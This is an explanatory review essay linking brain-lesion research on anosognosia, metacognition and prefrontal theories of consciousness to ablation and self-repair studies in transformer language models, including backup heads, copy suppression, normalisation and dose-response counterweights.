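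Researchers have mostly studied anosognosia for hemiplegia, in which a person with one side of the body paralysed, typically by a stroke, denies being paralysed. *Case report of anosognosia for hemiplegia* describes several explanations:

- **Denial.** Patients protect themselves from distressing news. Weinstein and Kahn asked relatives what the patients had been like before, and found that those with anosognosia had more often coped with problems by denying them.
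- **Missing feedback.** Patients have lost sensation in the limb as well as movement, so they don't receive the signals that would tell them it is weak.
- **Phantom movement.** Patients feel the paralysed limb move when they try to move it.
- **Cognitive impairment.** Patients can no longer put the evidence together and draw the conclusion.

More recent work focuses on how the brain monitors action. When people decide to lift an arm, they anticipate the movement and check whether it happens. If a stroke damages this check, a patient may mistake the intention to move for the movement itself. *Anosognosia for hemiplegia as a tripartite disconnection syndrome* (Pacella, Foulon and colleagues, 2019) attributes the condition to broken connections between brain regions, the kind of damage that left Dejerine's patient unable to read. These explanations are compatible, and different ones may apply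 to different patients.

In 2009 Aikaterini Fotopoulou and colleagues reported that a patient with this condition became aware of the paralysis after watching a video of themselves. *Metacognition and Perspective-Taking in Alzheimer's Disease* describes a later report on two more patients, one tested 15 days after a stroke and the other 89 days after. Both recovered awareness when they saw themselves on video. The patient tested at 15 days might have been about to recover anyway, since anosognosia often fades in the first weeks, but this is less likely for the patient tested at 89 days.

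These patients could still understand that they were paralysed and say so once they saw it from the outside. The stroke therefore hadn't destroyed their ability to report paralysis, and had more likely disrupted the information that the report normally relies on. But because the patients learned of their paralysis by watching, much as a doctor would, their new awareness isn't evidence that the usual internal route had started working again.

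The evidence for video as a treatment is less clear. *Systematic Review of the Treatment of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia in Stroke* (2025) found that some treatments had only brief effects, but that video feedback and exercises in which patients compare what they intended with what they did seemed more promising. It is also unclear whether patients need to see themselves. In a study of people with psychosis, one group watched videos of their own acute episodes and another watched an actor play a psychotic person. Both groups became more aware of their symptoms. R's reaction to the lemon shows that even a direct demonstration doesn't always help.

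### Confidence after prefrontal damage

Damage to the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, on the upper outer side of the frontal lobe, often accompanies poor awareness of cognitive problems, according to *Insight and executive functions in acquired brain injury* (2026). Studies of such awareness often use questionnaires, which patients may answer inaccurately for different reasons. Someone who wrongly claims to have a good memory may be relying on an old opinion of themselves or may fail to notice new lapses. Researchers can instead measure how well people monitor themselves by asking them to rate their confidence in each of many answers and comparing those ratings with the answers' accuracy.

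*Domain-specific impairment in metacognitive accuracy following anterior prefrontal lesions* (Fleming, Ryu and colleagues, 2014) did this with seven patients whose surgery had damaged the anterior prefrontal cortex, at the very front of the brain. The study compared these patients with 11 patients with temporal lobe lesions and 19 healthy people. In the perception task, participants saw two circles of dots for 0.7 seconds and chose the one with more dots. In the memory task, they studied a list of 50 words, then saw pairs of words and picked the one they had studied from each pair. Participants did 200 trials of each task and rated their confidence from 1 to 6 after every answer.

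Simply correlating confidence with accuracy would have been misleading, because people who find a task easier also tend to give more informative ratings. Fleming and colleagues used a ratio that corrects for this:

metacognitive efficiency = meta-*d′* / *d′*

Here *d′* measures how well someone tells the two options apart. Meta-*d′* is the *d′* at which an ideal judge of their own answers would give confidence ratings that separate right from wrong answers as well as this person's ratings do. A meta-*d′*/*d′* ratio of 1 means the ratings are as informative as the person's performance allows. A ratio of 0.5 means they are only as informative as those of an ideal judge with half the person's *d′*.

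| | Anterior prefrontal lesions | Temporal lobe lesions | Healthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception: correct answers | 65.9% | 65.6% | 64.6% |
| Perception: average confidence | 3.91 | 3.83 | 4.15 |
| Perception: efficiency | 0.46 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Memory: efficiency | 1.04 | 0.92 | 1.09 |

The patients with prefrontal lesions judged the dots as well as everyone else and were about as confident on average, but their confidence was a much poorer guide to whether a particular answer was right. Comparing average confidence alone would not have revealed this effect of the lesions on their self-reports.

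Judgements of memory seemed unaffected, so Fleming and colleagues argue that the brain doesn't have one general mechanism for judging its own accuracy. They acknowledge that this is a single dissociation, so judging one's perception might be more demanding than judging one's memory. They consider this unlikely because both tasks required a choice between two options and a confidence rating, and the efficiency measure allows for differences in performance. But this similarity in form doesn't show that the tasks need the same amount of whatever the lesion removed.

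The patients were also all tested at least six months after surgery, so they might have lost and then regained the ability to judge their memory. Fleming and colleagues concede this, but add that such recovery couldn't explain why the patients still had trouble judging their perception.

Experiments on macaques are also evidence against a neat division between memory and perception. Kwok, Cai and Buckley (2019), in *Mnemonic Introspection in Macaques Is Dependent on Superior Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex*, found that monkeys needed this region, but not the orbitofrontal cortex above the eyes, to judge their own memory. The paper also cites two studies in which temporarily inactivating dorsal or anterior prefrontal areas disrupted similar judgements. These areas may normally contribute to memory judgements, and Fleming and colleagues' patients may have had time to compensate for the damage.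 Alternatively, the inactivations may have disturbed other regions, as in Otchy and colleagues' rats. The monkeys also bet on their answers instead of rating their confidence, so their results aren't directly comparable with the patients'.

### Does consciousness need the prefrontal cortex?

Boly, Massimini and colleagues (2017) argue in *Are the Neural Correlates of Consciousness in the Front* that lesions contradict theories of consciousness that give the prefrontal cortex an essential role. A surgeon removed most of both frontal lobes from a man known as Patient A, sparing Broca's area and a region involved in movement. Patient A later toured a neurological institute in a party of five that included two distinguished neurologists, and for more than an hour nobody noticed anything unusual. A patient known as KM lost nearly all of the prefrontal cortex on both sides in an operation for epilepsy,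 and his IQ rose. Another man fell on an iron spike that went through both frontal lobes. He later married, brought up two children and worked, and he never complained of problems with perception.

By contrast, damage to the back of the cortex can remove particular kinds of experience, such as colour or the recognition of faces. Boly and colleagues also cite a study of patients who were still in a vegetative state a year after a head injury. In 98% of them, the injury had damaged the rear of the corpus callosum, which connects the back halves of the two hemispheres. Frontal damage didn't predict which patients would remain in that state. However, an injury that tears fibres deep in the brain probably does a lot of other damage, which weakens this evidence. Boly and colleagues accept that extensive damage to the back of the cortex on both sides is extremely rare. Patient A therefore has no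 good counterpart who is missing the back of the cortex but has the front intact.

In a companion article, *Should a Few Null Findings Falsify Prefrontal Theories of Conscious Perception?*, Brian Odegaard, Robert Knight and Hakwan Lau replied that the lesions were incomplete and the tests were not sensitive enough to detect subtle losses.

The objection that the lesions were incomplete has some merit. Even KM kept a little prefrontal cortex, and a theory might require only part of the region to be intact. But the objection depends on a small remnant being able to function as the whole region did, or on other regions being able to replace it. Either could be true, but each is a specific claim about the brain that needs its own evidence. Philippi and colleagues provided such evidence when they checked whether the remnant of R's insula was still working.

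Experiments with monkeys offer some support for the prefrontal side. *A little history goes a long way* describes how Nakamura and Mishkin removed the frontal and parietal cortex from one hemisphere and stopped visual information from reaching those regions in the other. The monkeys behaved as if blind and didn't recover, although their visual cortex was intact. This suggests that visual cortex alone isn't enough for visually guided behaviour. The lesions also involved the parietal lobe, so the result doesn't single out the prefrontal cortex, and monkeys can't say what they see.

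The objection about insensitive tests applies more widely. A neurologist who talks with a patient for an hour would hardly notice the deficit that Fleming and colleagues measured over hundreds of trials. Boly and colleagues cite a study in which people with frontal damage needed slightly longer or clearer glimpses to see images that appeared for 16 milliseconds before another image masked them. They argue that the patients still saw the images, so the damaged regions may only influence how easily an experience arises. That is a reasonable answer to the claim that the prefrontal cortex is necessary for all experience, but it doesn't rule out a smaller contribution.

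Both sides also rely on what patients say, which can mislead in either direction. Some people with damage to the medial frontal lobe lie awake and follow the examiner with their eyes but don't respond to requests. Those who recover typically say that they were conscious all along but had no motivation to respond. R, by contrast, sincerely but mistakenly reported smelling a lemon. When patients say their vision is normal, researchers therefore need to test what they can see, just as they needed to blindfold R to test his claim.

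The cases that Boly and colleagues collected show that people can be conscious without a largely intact prefrontal cortex, but the prefrontal cortex may still contribute to experience in a healthy brain. R's case leaves open the same possibility for the insula, for the same reason.

A null finding can be more informative if researchers show that their test would have detected an effect. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (2025) recorded brain activity in 256 people as they looked at images. Global neuronal workspace theory, which gives the prefrontal cortex a central role, predicted a burst of activity there when an image disappeared. The researchers generally didn't find it. The study also contradicted a main prediction of integrated information theory, which emphasises the back of the cortex. *Beyond Cortical Signatures*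 (2026) notes that the same prefrontal sites had responded strongly when the image appeared, and that other regions responded when it disappeared, so insensitive measurement can't explain the missing prefrontal burst. A lesion study could include a similar check by giving patients like KM a test that has already revealed deficits after smaller prefrontal lesions.

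## What happens inside a transformer when a component is removed?

Researchers can run a prompt through an intact transformer, run it again with one component ablated, and compare the outputs of every later component in the two runs. Neuroscientists can't make the equivalent comparison, because the same brain can't be recorded at the same moment with and without a lesion. The weights of the later components are the same in both runs, so if these components compensate for the loss, they do so only because their input has changed.

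Researchers first described such compensation in 2022, in a small model doing a simple task.

### Backup heads

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced how GPT-2 small, a model with 144 attention heads, completes sentences about two people, for example "After Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". GPT-2 small prefers "Mary" to "John" in 99.3% of such sentences, and the average margin between the two logits is 3.56. The researchers found 26 heads that do most of the work, in three main steps:

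1. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice.
2. Others carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it steers later heads away from "John".
3. Three "name mover" heads attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and raise its logit.

Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once to check whether they had missed any heads that do the third step. They replaced each head's output with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. This average could still signal that a name was due, but not which one. The margin fell by only 5%, which surprised the researchers.

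Other heads contributed more to "Mary" than before. Wang and colleagues picked out eight, using a cutoff they admit was arbitrary, and called them backup name movers. Four behave much like the original name movers, two attend equally to both names and copy both, and two attend mostly to "John".

*Conditional Co-Ablation* repeated the experiment in 2026 and measured the response in more detail. Removing the name movers lowered the margin from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Holding the backups at their outputs from the intact model during this removal lowered the margin by a further 0.57, so the repair depended on the backups changing their output. Removing both groups together did 1.9 times as much damage as expected from their separate effects.

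The paper also proves that a perfectly dormant backup can be indistinguishable from a useless head in the intact model, even given its activation, its gradient and the effect of removing it alone. The backups in GPT-2 small weren't perfectly dormant, but they were still hard to find. The best method that used only the intact model ranked a backup above another head about 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Ranking heads by how much their importance grew after the name movers were removed raised this to 94%. The figure dropped to about 40% when the researchers instead removed other sets of three heads whose loss did similar damage, so the backups respond specifically to the loss of the name movers.

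### Copy suppression

Two heads in GPT-2 small counteract the name movers by lowering the logit of the name they attend to. After Wang and colleagues removed the name movers, these heads lowered that logit less, and one of them even began to favour the right answer. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explains how one of them, L10H7, works. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love", because words that have already appeared often appear again. L10H7 attends to the earlier "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. When the researchers deleted everything else the head does, 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions for ordinary web text remained.

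Copy suppression makes some self-repair inevitable. L10H7 attends to "Mary" because earlier heads have already predicted "Mary", so without the name movers it has less to suppress. McDougall and colleagues added up the changes in all the later heads' contributions after the removal, and the two suppressing heads accounted for 39% of the total. The backup heads respond differently:

| | While the name movers predict "Mary" | After their removal |
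|---|---|---|
| Suppressing head | Attends more to "Mary" and lowers its logit | Attends less, so it subtracts less |
| Backup head | Attends less to "Mary" | Attends more, so it adds more |

A suppressing head already acts as a counterweight to the name movers in the intact model. It is less clear what triggers the backups. McDougall and colleagues removed the part of the name movers' output that directly raises the logit of "Mary", and most backups behaved much as before. Something else in that output must hold them back, but the researchers didn't identify it.

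It was also unclear why a model would have backups. Wang and colleagues suspected the cause was dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to rely on any one of them.

### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues tested a model that had trained without any dropout, a 7-billion-parameter member of the Chinchilla family with 32 layers. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and measured the importance of each layer in two ways:

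- **Unembedding.** They converted the layer's output straight into logits and read off its contribution to the model's top answer. This is the direct effect.
- **Ablation.** They replaced the layer's output with its output on other prompts and recorded how far the logit of the top answer fell. This is the total effect.

Ablation should give the larger of the two measurements, because it removes the layer's own contribution and may also remove information that later layers use. For most layers and prompts, however, it gave the smaller, and the two measurements were poorly correlated outside the late layers.

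McGrath and colleagues compared the intact and ablated runs layer by layer. In one example, when they ablated attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed much more to the answer, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when someone cuts one off. In the intact model, the late MLP layers lowered the logit of the most likely word, which McGrath and colleagues call erasure. Once the ablated layer no longer promoted that word, the MLP layers lowered its logit less.

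For ablations in the middle of the network, the attention and MLP responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Attention layers contributed considerably after early ablations, but after an ablation at layer 23, nearly all of the response came from MLP layers erasing less. At that layer, the size of the lost contribution explained 92% of the variance in the response.

These results show that self-repair does not require dropout, although dropout might still encourage backups in models trained with it. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training sometimes breaks parts of a network by accident, which would reward robustness as dropout does.

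They also don't show whether layer 20 restores only the answer's logit or also the other information that layer 18 would have supplied. The difference could matter a great deal for self-reports, because a model might still answer "yes" when asked whether it can multiply but lack the information it needs to answer a follow-up question.

### Measuring self-repair

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, moved from selected tasks to ordinary text and from whole layers to single heads. They define self-repair as the part of the change in the correct token's logit that the ablated head's own contribution doesn't explain:

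self-repair = Δlogit − Δdirect effect

Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct token. Replacing its output with one from an unrelated text removes nearly all of that, so the change in direct effect is −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. The same head could give any of these results:

| Change in the logit | Self-repair | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
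| −0.5 | 0 | No net response |
| −0.2 | 0.3 | Partial repair |
| 0 | 0.5 | Complete repair |
| +0.1 | 0.6 | Repair overshoots |
| −0.7 | −0.2 | Downstream breakage |

Rushing and Nanda ablated heads one at a time in models from several families, using up to a million tokens of text per model. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, but it was usually incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token. For the same head, the model might make up almost none of the loss on one token and overcompensate on the next, predicting the correct token better without the head. For some heads, the direct effect bore no clear relation to the change in the logit. Removing single heads didn't give cleaner results than removing whole layers, although the researchers had hoped it would.

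This variation makes self-reports harder to study. A "yes" in reply to one question is a single token, and the average repair of a head over a million tokens is a poor guide to the repair on that token. Averaging over many questions can also mislead, since a mean change of zero may come from large changes in opposite directions that cancel out.

Downstream breakage means that later components do worse because of the ablation. Rushing and Nanda name it but don't study it. It occurs in the name circuit, where some heads steer the name movers away from "John". When Wang and colleagues replaced these heads' outputs with outputs that pointed to the wrong name, the name movers copied "John", and the margin fell from 3.55 to −3.16. The name movers were intact but failed because their input had changed, as undamaged brain regions do in diaschisis.

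"Breakage" is a slightly misleading term because the formula will show it when any component that works through later components is removed, even if those later components respond correctly to the input they receive. The formula also gives only the net result. If one later head repairs 0.3 and another loses 0.3, self-repair is zero although both have changed.

### Repair by normalisation

Some self-repair happens without any head or neuron responding. Just before a transformer converts the residual stream into logits, it divides the stream by a number proportional to the stream's length as a vector. If an ablation shortens the stream, the model divides by a smaller number, and everything that remains in the stream has a larger effect on the logits.

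Rushing and Nanda derive the size of the effect for a head with no heads or MLP layers after it. Let *r* be the final residual stream, *u* the direction that raises the correct token's logit, *h* the change in the head's output, and *S′* the new divisor. Leaving out constant terms, the derivation goes as follows:

1. In the intact model, logit = (*r* · *u*) / *S*.
2. After the ablation, new logit = ((*r* + *h*) · *u*) / *S′*.
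3. The change in direct effect, measured with the old divisor, is (*h* · *u*) / *S*.
4. Therefore new logit = (*S*/*S′*) × (logit + Δdirect effect).

Subtracting the old logit and the change in direct effect leaves

self-repair = (*S*/*S′* − 1) × (logit + Δdirect effect)

Suppose a head contributes 0.5 to a logit of 10. If *S*/*S′* is 1.02, self-repair is 0.02 × 9.5 = 0.19, and ablating the head lowers the logit by 0.31 instead of 0.5. If the ratio is 1.06, self-repair is 0.57, and the logit ends up slightly higher than before. A small change in length has a large effect because it rescales the remaining 9.5, which is much larger than the head's contribution.

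Rushing and Nanda suggest that ablations tend to reduce the norm of the residual stream because components often write in similar directions. This is especially likely when a head strongly promotes the correct token, since other components are probably promoting it too.

Normalisation can't change which of two answers is ahead, because it multiplies both logits by the same factor. If removing a head cuts the lead of "yes" over "no" from 2 to 1, normalisation may restore part of that lead, but if the removal puts "no" ahead by 1, normalisation will widen the lead of "no". So normalisation alone can't explain why a model still says "yes" when removing the head would otherwise have switched its answer to "no".

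It is uncertain how much self-repair comes from normalisation. Rushing and Nanda's summary gives a figure of "possibly 30%", which is a share of the head's direct effect, not of the repair. For each head, they took the 2% of tokens on which its direct effect was largest, divided the repair due to normalisation by that direct effect, and limited each result to between 0 and 100%. The averages were around 30% in many layers. Without the limits, they were too extreme to interpret. Rushing and Nanda note that the figure might partly reflect how often normalisation restored more than the head had contributed, and they treat it as a sign that the effect exists rather than as a precise estimate.

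Two measurements from 2026 suggest that normalisation plays a smaller role in other settings. Ahmad and colleagues found that it explained at most 4.5% of the response they checked in four instruction-tuned models. They changed the signal in only one or two neurons, which probably had little effect on the length of the residual stream vector. *Conditional Co-Ablation* held the normalisation divisor fixed in the name circuit and found that the backup heads kept about 80% of their growth in importance.

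The effect also depends on what replaces the head's output. Rushing and Nanda compared three replacements for one head in a small Pythia model, again on the tokens where it mattered most:

| Replacement | Tokens on which the divisor shrank |
|---|---|
| Output from another text | 90.66% |
| Average output | 98.75% |
| Zero | 100% |

Zeroing the output of a different head in the last layer of the same model sometimes raised the correct token's logit, even though the head had been promoting that token. No head or MLP layer came after it, so only normalisation could have caused the rise. For one head in GPT-2 small, however, all three replacements changed the divisor by similar amounts.

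Rushing and Nanda advise researchers to avoid zero ablation or to hold the normalization divisor at its intact value. Researchers who lesion weights can't avoid zero ablation, because zeroing a head's output matrix zeroes the head's output at every token. Holding the divisor at its intact value works for a fixed prompt, but once the damaged model writes different text from the intact one, there is no matching intact value to use.

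### Neurons that erase

Rushing and Nanda also examined the MLP layers that McGrath and colleagues had described as performing erasure. They found neurons there that counteract the output of other components, like the heads that suppress copying.

In most of the cases examined, the neuron that repaired the most had been lowering the correct token's logit in the intact model and lowered it less after the ablation. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons in each MLP layer, the top neuron alone made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in more than 40% of instances.

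The neurons that compensated for a removed attention head differed from prompt to prompt. For one head in a small Pythia model, Rushing and Nanda listed the ten neurons that compensated most on each token, and no neuron appeared on more than 16% of the lists. Roughly 40% of the neurons in the final layer also changed a little in one direction or the other, and many of these changes cancelled out. Removing the neurons that compensate on one question therefore can't be relied on to prevent compensation on the next.

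### Does self-repair weaken in larger models?

The studies up to 2024 used different tasks and ablations, so their results don't show how self-repair changes with size. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, gave the name task to six Pythia models with between 410 million and 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same data in the same order. In each model they zeroed enough of the heads that retrieve the right name to remove about 0.8 logits of direct contribution. They then accounted for the change in the margin between the two names:

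lost margin = removed contribution − weaker suppression − other heads − MLP layers − normalisation

| Model | Removed contribution | Weaker suppression | Other heads | MLP layers | Normalisation | Lost margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.17 | −0.01 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.05 | 1.11 | −0.09 | 0.05 | −0.23 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
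| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.56 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.58 |

(Rounding means that some rows don't add up exactly.)

The three smallest models did slightly better after losing the heads, whereas about two thirds of the damage remained in the largest. Although the small models had similar results, the 410M model compensated mostly through weaker suppression and the 1B model mostly through other heads, one of which supplied at least 90% of the positive response.

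Suppression contributed less in the 12B model because the intact model had less of it, 0.2 logits compared with 1.1 in the 410M model. Gupta and colleagues suggest that small models overestimate the right name in their middle layers and then correct the overestimate, while larger models need less correction. Suppression and the overestimate broadly rose and fell together during training, which fits this explanation but doesn't establish it.

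Later components in large models do respond to an ablation, even though the net repair is weak. When Gupta and colleagues held the main backup heads of the 12B model at their outputs from the intact model, the lost margin rose from 0.58 to 0.88. When they also held the suppressing heads, it rose to 1.02, more than the 0.85 they had originally removed. In the 2.8B model, the same procedure produced a loss of 1.77, about twice the 0.89 removed. The heads' responses had apparently been masking damage elsewhere downstream, although holding a head at its old output also changes what later layers receive.

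Self-repair also occurs after partial damage to weights. Gupta and colleagues rounded the weights of the retrieval heads to 4-bit numbers, which leaves the heads working but less precise. In the 410M model, deliberately crude rounding removed 1.70 logits of direct contribution from ten heads, but the margin fell by only 0.54. With better rounding, 55% of the loss in direct contribution reached the output in the 410M model and 91% in the 12B model. The OPT family showed a similar rise, from 41% at 125 million parameters to 98% at 6.7 billion.

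How much of the loss a model repairs seems to depend on the task and the ablation as well as the model's size. Gupta and colleagues tested one kind of sentence, and their 6.9B model repaired only about a third of the loss. McGrath and colleagues' model, which was nearly the same size, repaired about 70% after ablations in its middle layers. It would therefore be premature to conclude that self-repair hardly matters in the much larger models people use today.

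### When an ablation seems to do nothing

Suppose a researcher asks a model whether it can multiply, and one head adds 2 to the margin of "yes" over "no". The researcher then removes the head, and the margin stays the same. By the formula, self-repair is 2. The head contributed to the answer, but later components, normalisation or both offset its loss. Rushing and Nanda ask what the "true effect" of such a head is, since one could call it either irrelevant or important but compensated for.

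Rushing and Nanda are less worried about repair in searches for circuits, where researchers only need to know whether a component matters. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, and repair is usually incomplete, so removing one of them should still have a visible effect. This argument is weaker for self-reports, because they accept that repair can be complete on narrow tasks, as it was in the three smallest Pythia models, and a yes-or-no question about one ability is a narrow task.

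The meaning of an unchanged answer also depends on what restored it. Backup name movers read the names in the prompt, so an answer they restore still depends on which name is right. A self-report restored by similar backups could still be self-knowledge. Normalisation and weaker suppression add no information and only strengthen whichever answer the remaining components already promote, which might reflect an accurate signal or a bias towards "yes".

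The formula's more basic limitation, as Rushing and Nanda acknowledge, is that it covers only the repair of direct effects. A head that works on an earlier part of the conversation has no direct effect on the answer, so its self-repair equals the change in the logit. If removing the head ruins the report, the formula counts this as breakage. If the report survives because another head supplies the same information, the measured self-repair is zero, the same as for a head that never mattered. Much of a reporting pathway probably consists of such heads.

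## Is self-repair a response to damage?

Ahmad and colleagues argue that, in self-repair, later components stop counteracting an earlier one when its signal disappears. The term "self-repair" suggests instead that the later components start doing something new when the earlier one fails.

An ordinary ablation can't distinguish this from a backup that switches on, because it compares the model only with and without the component. Ahmad and colleagues therefore varied the component's signal in steps.

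### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad and colleagues gave four instruction-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters short factual statements and asked whether each was true or false. Every true statement had a false partner that differed in a single fact, as "The Louvre is in Rome" differs from "The Louvre is in Paris". In each model, one or two MLP neurons, which they call the core, accounted for much of the verdict. Replacing these neurons' values with those from the partner statement cut the margin between the right and the wrong answer by 53 to 57%.

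Suppose a core neuron has an activation of 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner. The midpoint, 4, doesn't favour either answer. Ahmad and colleagues express any other value as a dose, λ:

λ = 2 × (midpoint − new value) / (value on the partner − value on this statement)

On the true statement, leaving the neuron at 6 gives λ = 1, the intact state. A value of 4 gives λ = 0, which is neutral, and a value of 2 gives λ = −1, a full reversal. Zeroing the neuron gives 2 × (4 − 0) / (2 − 6) = −2, which pushes the model towards "False" harder than the false statement does. On the false statement, zeroing the neuron gives λ = +2 and strengthens the correct answer. Zero ablation therefore sets λ to a value that the experimenter didn't choose and that differs between prompts, rather than simply removing the neuron's signal.

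To measure how a later unit responds, Ahmad and colleagues nest one intervention inside another:

1. They set the core to a chosen dose and let everything after it respond.
2. They run the partner statement with its core at the mirror-image value and record the later unit's activation.
3. They put that activation into the first run and measure how far the margin for the right answer falls.

The fall is the unit's contribution, E, at that dose. A positive E means that the unit supports the right answer, and a negative E means that it opposes it. Within a moderate range of doses, the contribution roughly follows a straight line:

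E(λ) = own + γλ

"Own" is what the unit contributes when the core is neutral, and γ is its coupling to the core. A unit with a negative γ is a counterweight, and one with a positive γ is a relay. The table shows the published fits applied to three neurons in Mistral 7B.

| Neuron | own | γ | Intact (λ = 1) | Neutral (λ = 0) | Reversed (λ = −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterweight | −0.393 | −0.398 | −0.791 | −0.393 | 0.005 |
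| Counterweight that looks inactive | 0.095 | −0.093 | 0.002 | 0.095 | 0.188 |
| Relay | 0.070 | 0.042 | 0.112 | 0.070 | 0.028 |

The first neuron opposes the right answer by 0.791 in the intact model and by 0.393 once the core is neutral. A researcher who only deleted the core's signal would see the neuron's contribution rise by 0.398 and might call this compensation. The measured contributions were close to the line, at about −0.76 in the intact model and 0.04 at full reversal.

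According to the fit, two effects on the second neuron nearly cancel in the intact model. Information from elsewhere makes it support the right answer by 0.095, and its response to the core offsets nearly all of that. When the core's signal is removed, the offset disappears and the support remains, so the neuron looks like a backup that turns on only after damage.

### A line or a switch?

A unit that switched on after a loss would stay at its resting value until the core's signal had weakened enough, and then rise, whereas a unit that responds in proportion moves halfway when the signal is halfway gone. For the first neuron in the table, the linear prediction at λ = ½ is −0.592, midway between the intact and neutral values.

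Ahmad and colleagues fitted their lines to three doses (1, 0 and −1) and only then ran the doses of ½ and −½. This neuron's contributions missed the line by at most 2.1% of its range. Across all the units that the core could affect, the results were as follows:

| Model | Units tested | Coupled to the core | Counterweights | Relays | R² on the new doses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 20 | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0.91 |
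| Gemma-2-9B | 22 | 17 | 14 | 3 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16 | 14 | 9 | 5 | 0.90 |
| Mistral-7B | 23 | 19 | 11 | 8 | 0.65 |
| Total | 81 | 68 | 52 | 16 | |

Of the 13 units without a reliable slope, seven had slopes near zero and six narrowly missed the statistical cutoff. The four models showed the same kind of response before instruction tuning, so the tuning didn't create the counterweights.

The strength of the coupling can also be partly predicted from the weights. Ahmad and colleagues compared the direction in which the core writes to the residual stream with the directions that each later unit reads. The better the two matched, the stronger the measured coupling tended to be, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models. This comparison uses no prompts or ablations, so the intervention probably didn't create the coupling. However, the comparison can't show whether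 a unit is a counterweight or a relay, and it predicts the unit's effect in the intact model about as well as it predicts the slope.

The new doses lay between doses already in the fit, so they test whether the response is smooth more than whether it is linear. Ahmad and colleagues report that a slightly curved line fitted the new doses better than a straight one. The measurements are also averages over several hundred pairs of statements, so the response could look gradual even if a unit switched on at a different threshold for each pair.

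Even a perfectly straight line wouldn't rule out a backup that fills in gradually. In the toy self-repair circuit described earlier, B supplied exactly what A failed to supply, so its output rose in a straight line as A's fell. Rushing and Nanda suggested how such a backup might arise in a real model. Several heads may be able to do the same job, and the first to do it also writes a signal that the job is done, which suppresses the others. In support, they found a head in GPT-2 Medium whose direct effect shrank as they fed more of its own output back into its input. Such a head would count as a counterweight on the dose scale but as a backup in ordinary language. The dose experiments are therefore good evidence against an emergency switch with a common threshold, but weaker evidence against backups in general.

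### Back to the name circuit

Ahmad and colleagues chose the units for the true-or-false task themselves. They then tested the law on components that others had chosen, in the GPT-2 small circuit that completes sentences about Mary and John. They used two of the circuit's three name movers as the core and reversed the core's signal by exchanging the names.

Ten of the circuit's heads are in later layers, where the core can affect them. Seven followed the law, and all seven were counterweights, including five that earlier work had labelled backup name movers. L10H7, the head that suppresses copying, had a slope of −0.886, seven times as steep as the next steepest. Two heads hardly responded. The tenth head's response first fell and then rose as the dose changed, but it became nearly linear when the researchers reversed L10H7 along with the core.

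*Conditional Co-Ablation* describes the backup heads in this circuit as dormant until the name movers are removed. This is closer to the counterweight account than it sounds. The paper proves that the change in a head's effect after the removal is the sum of all its interactions with the removed heads, and a counterweight's slope reflects an interaction of this kind. The paper's method measures each head only twice, before and after the removal, so it can't show whether the change was gradual.

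However, the dose scale may miss part of what a deletion does. At the neutral dose, the name movers no longer favour Mary or John, but they still write whatever their outputs for the two sentences have in common, which could include a signal that a name has been copied. Deleting the heads removes that signal too. The signal could be suppressing the backups, since McDougall and colleagues had largely ruled out the part of the output that directly promotes "Mary" as the cause. Changing the dose would leave the signal in place, which might explain why the backups' slopes were so small (the largest was −0.127).

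### How far the account reaches

Apart from the name circuit, the evidence comes from one task, which Ahmad and colleagues measured at a single token. They chose units whose outputs promote or suppress words such as "true", "false" and "fake", so the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays may not hold for other units. They also acknowledge that their work doesn't rule out the possibility that a unit with no coupling in the intact model activates only under ablation.

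The response is linear in the dose only between the intact state and full reversal, and it flattens beyond that. Ordinary ablations often go beyond this range. In the true-or-false task, replacing a core neuron with its average gave doses as large as 5.1 on some pairs. In GPT-2 small, the same replacement put one name mover outside the range on 40% of pairs and the other on 8%. A researcher who zeroes weights can't control the dose, so the linear relationship can't predict precisely how a counterweight will respond to a weight lesion.

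Normalisation is another reason for caution. Ahmad and colleagues estimate that it accounts for at most 4.5% of the response, but they measured this by swapping in a signal from the opposite statement, which needn't reduce the residual stream's norm as deleting a component usually does. They say the figure doesn't apply to deletions, so Rushing and Nanda's larger estimate is the better guide for weight lesions.

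A zeroed component has the same output whatever state the model is in. Any component that used to counteract it now receives the same input from it in every state, so that component's response can't restore the lost information. If a model's stated confidence still rises and falls with its accuracy after such a lesion, the end of this counteracting effect can't explain why. Some other route must be carrying information about accuracy to the self-report.

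### Rebalancing without recovery

A brain injury sets off changes that continue for hours, weeks or months. In a model with fixed weights, all the compensation happens within the run, so a lesioned model given the same prompt a week later shows no further recovery. A reasonable parallel is the monkeys whose premotor neurons changed their activity as soon as the drug in their motor cortex took effect, not the zebra finches, whose HVC needed hours to regain its normal activity. Testing early and late helps neuroscientists separate a latent system from relearning, but it is useless for a model whose weights don't change.

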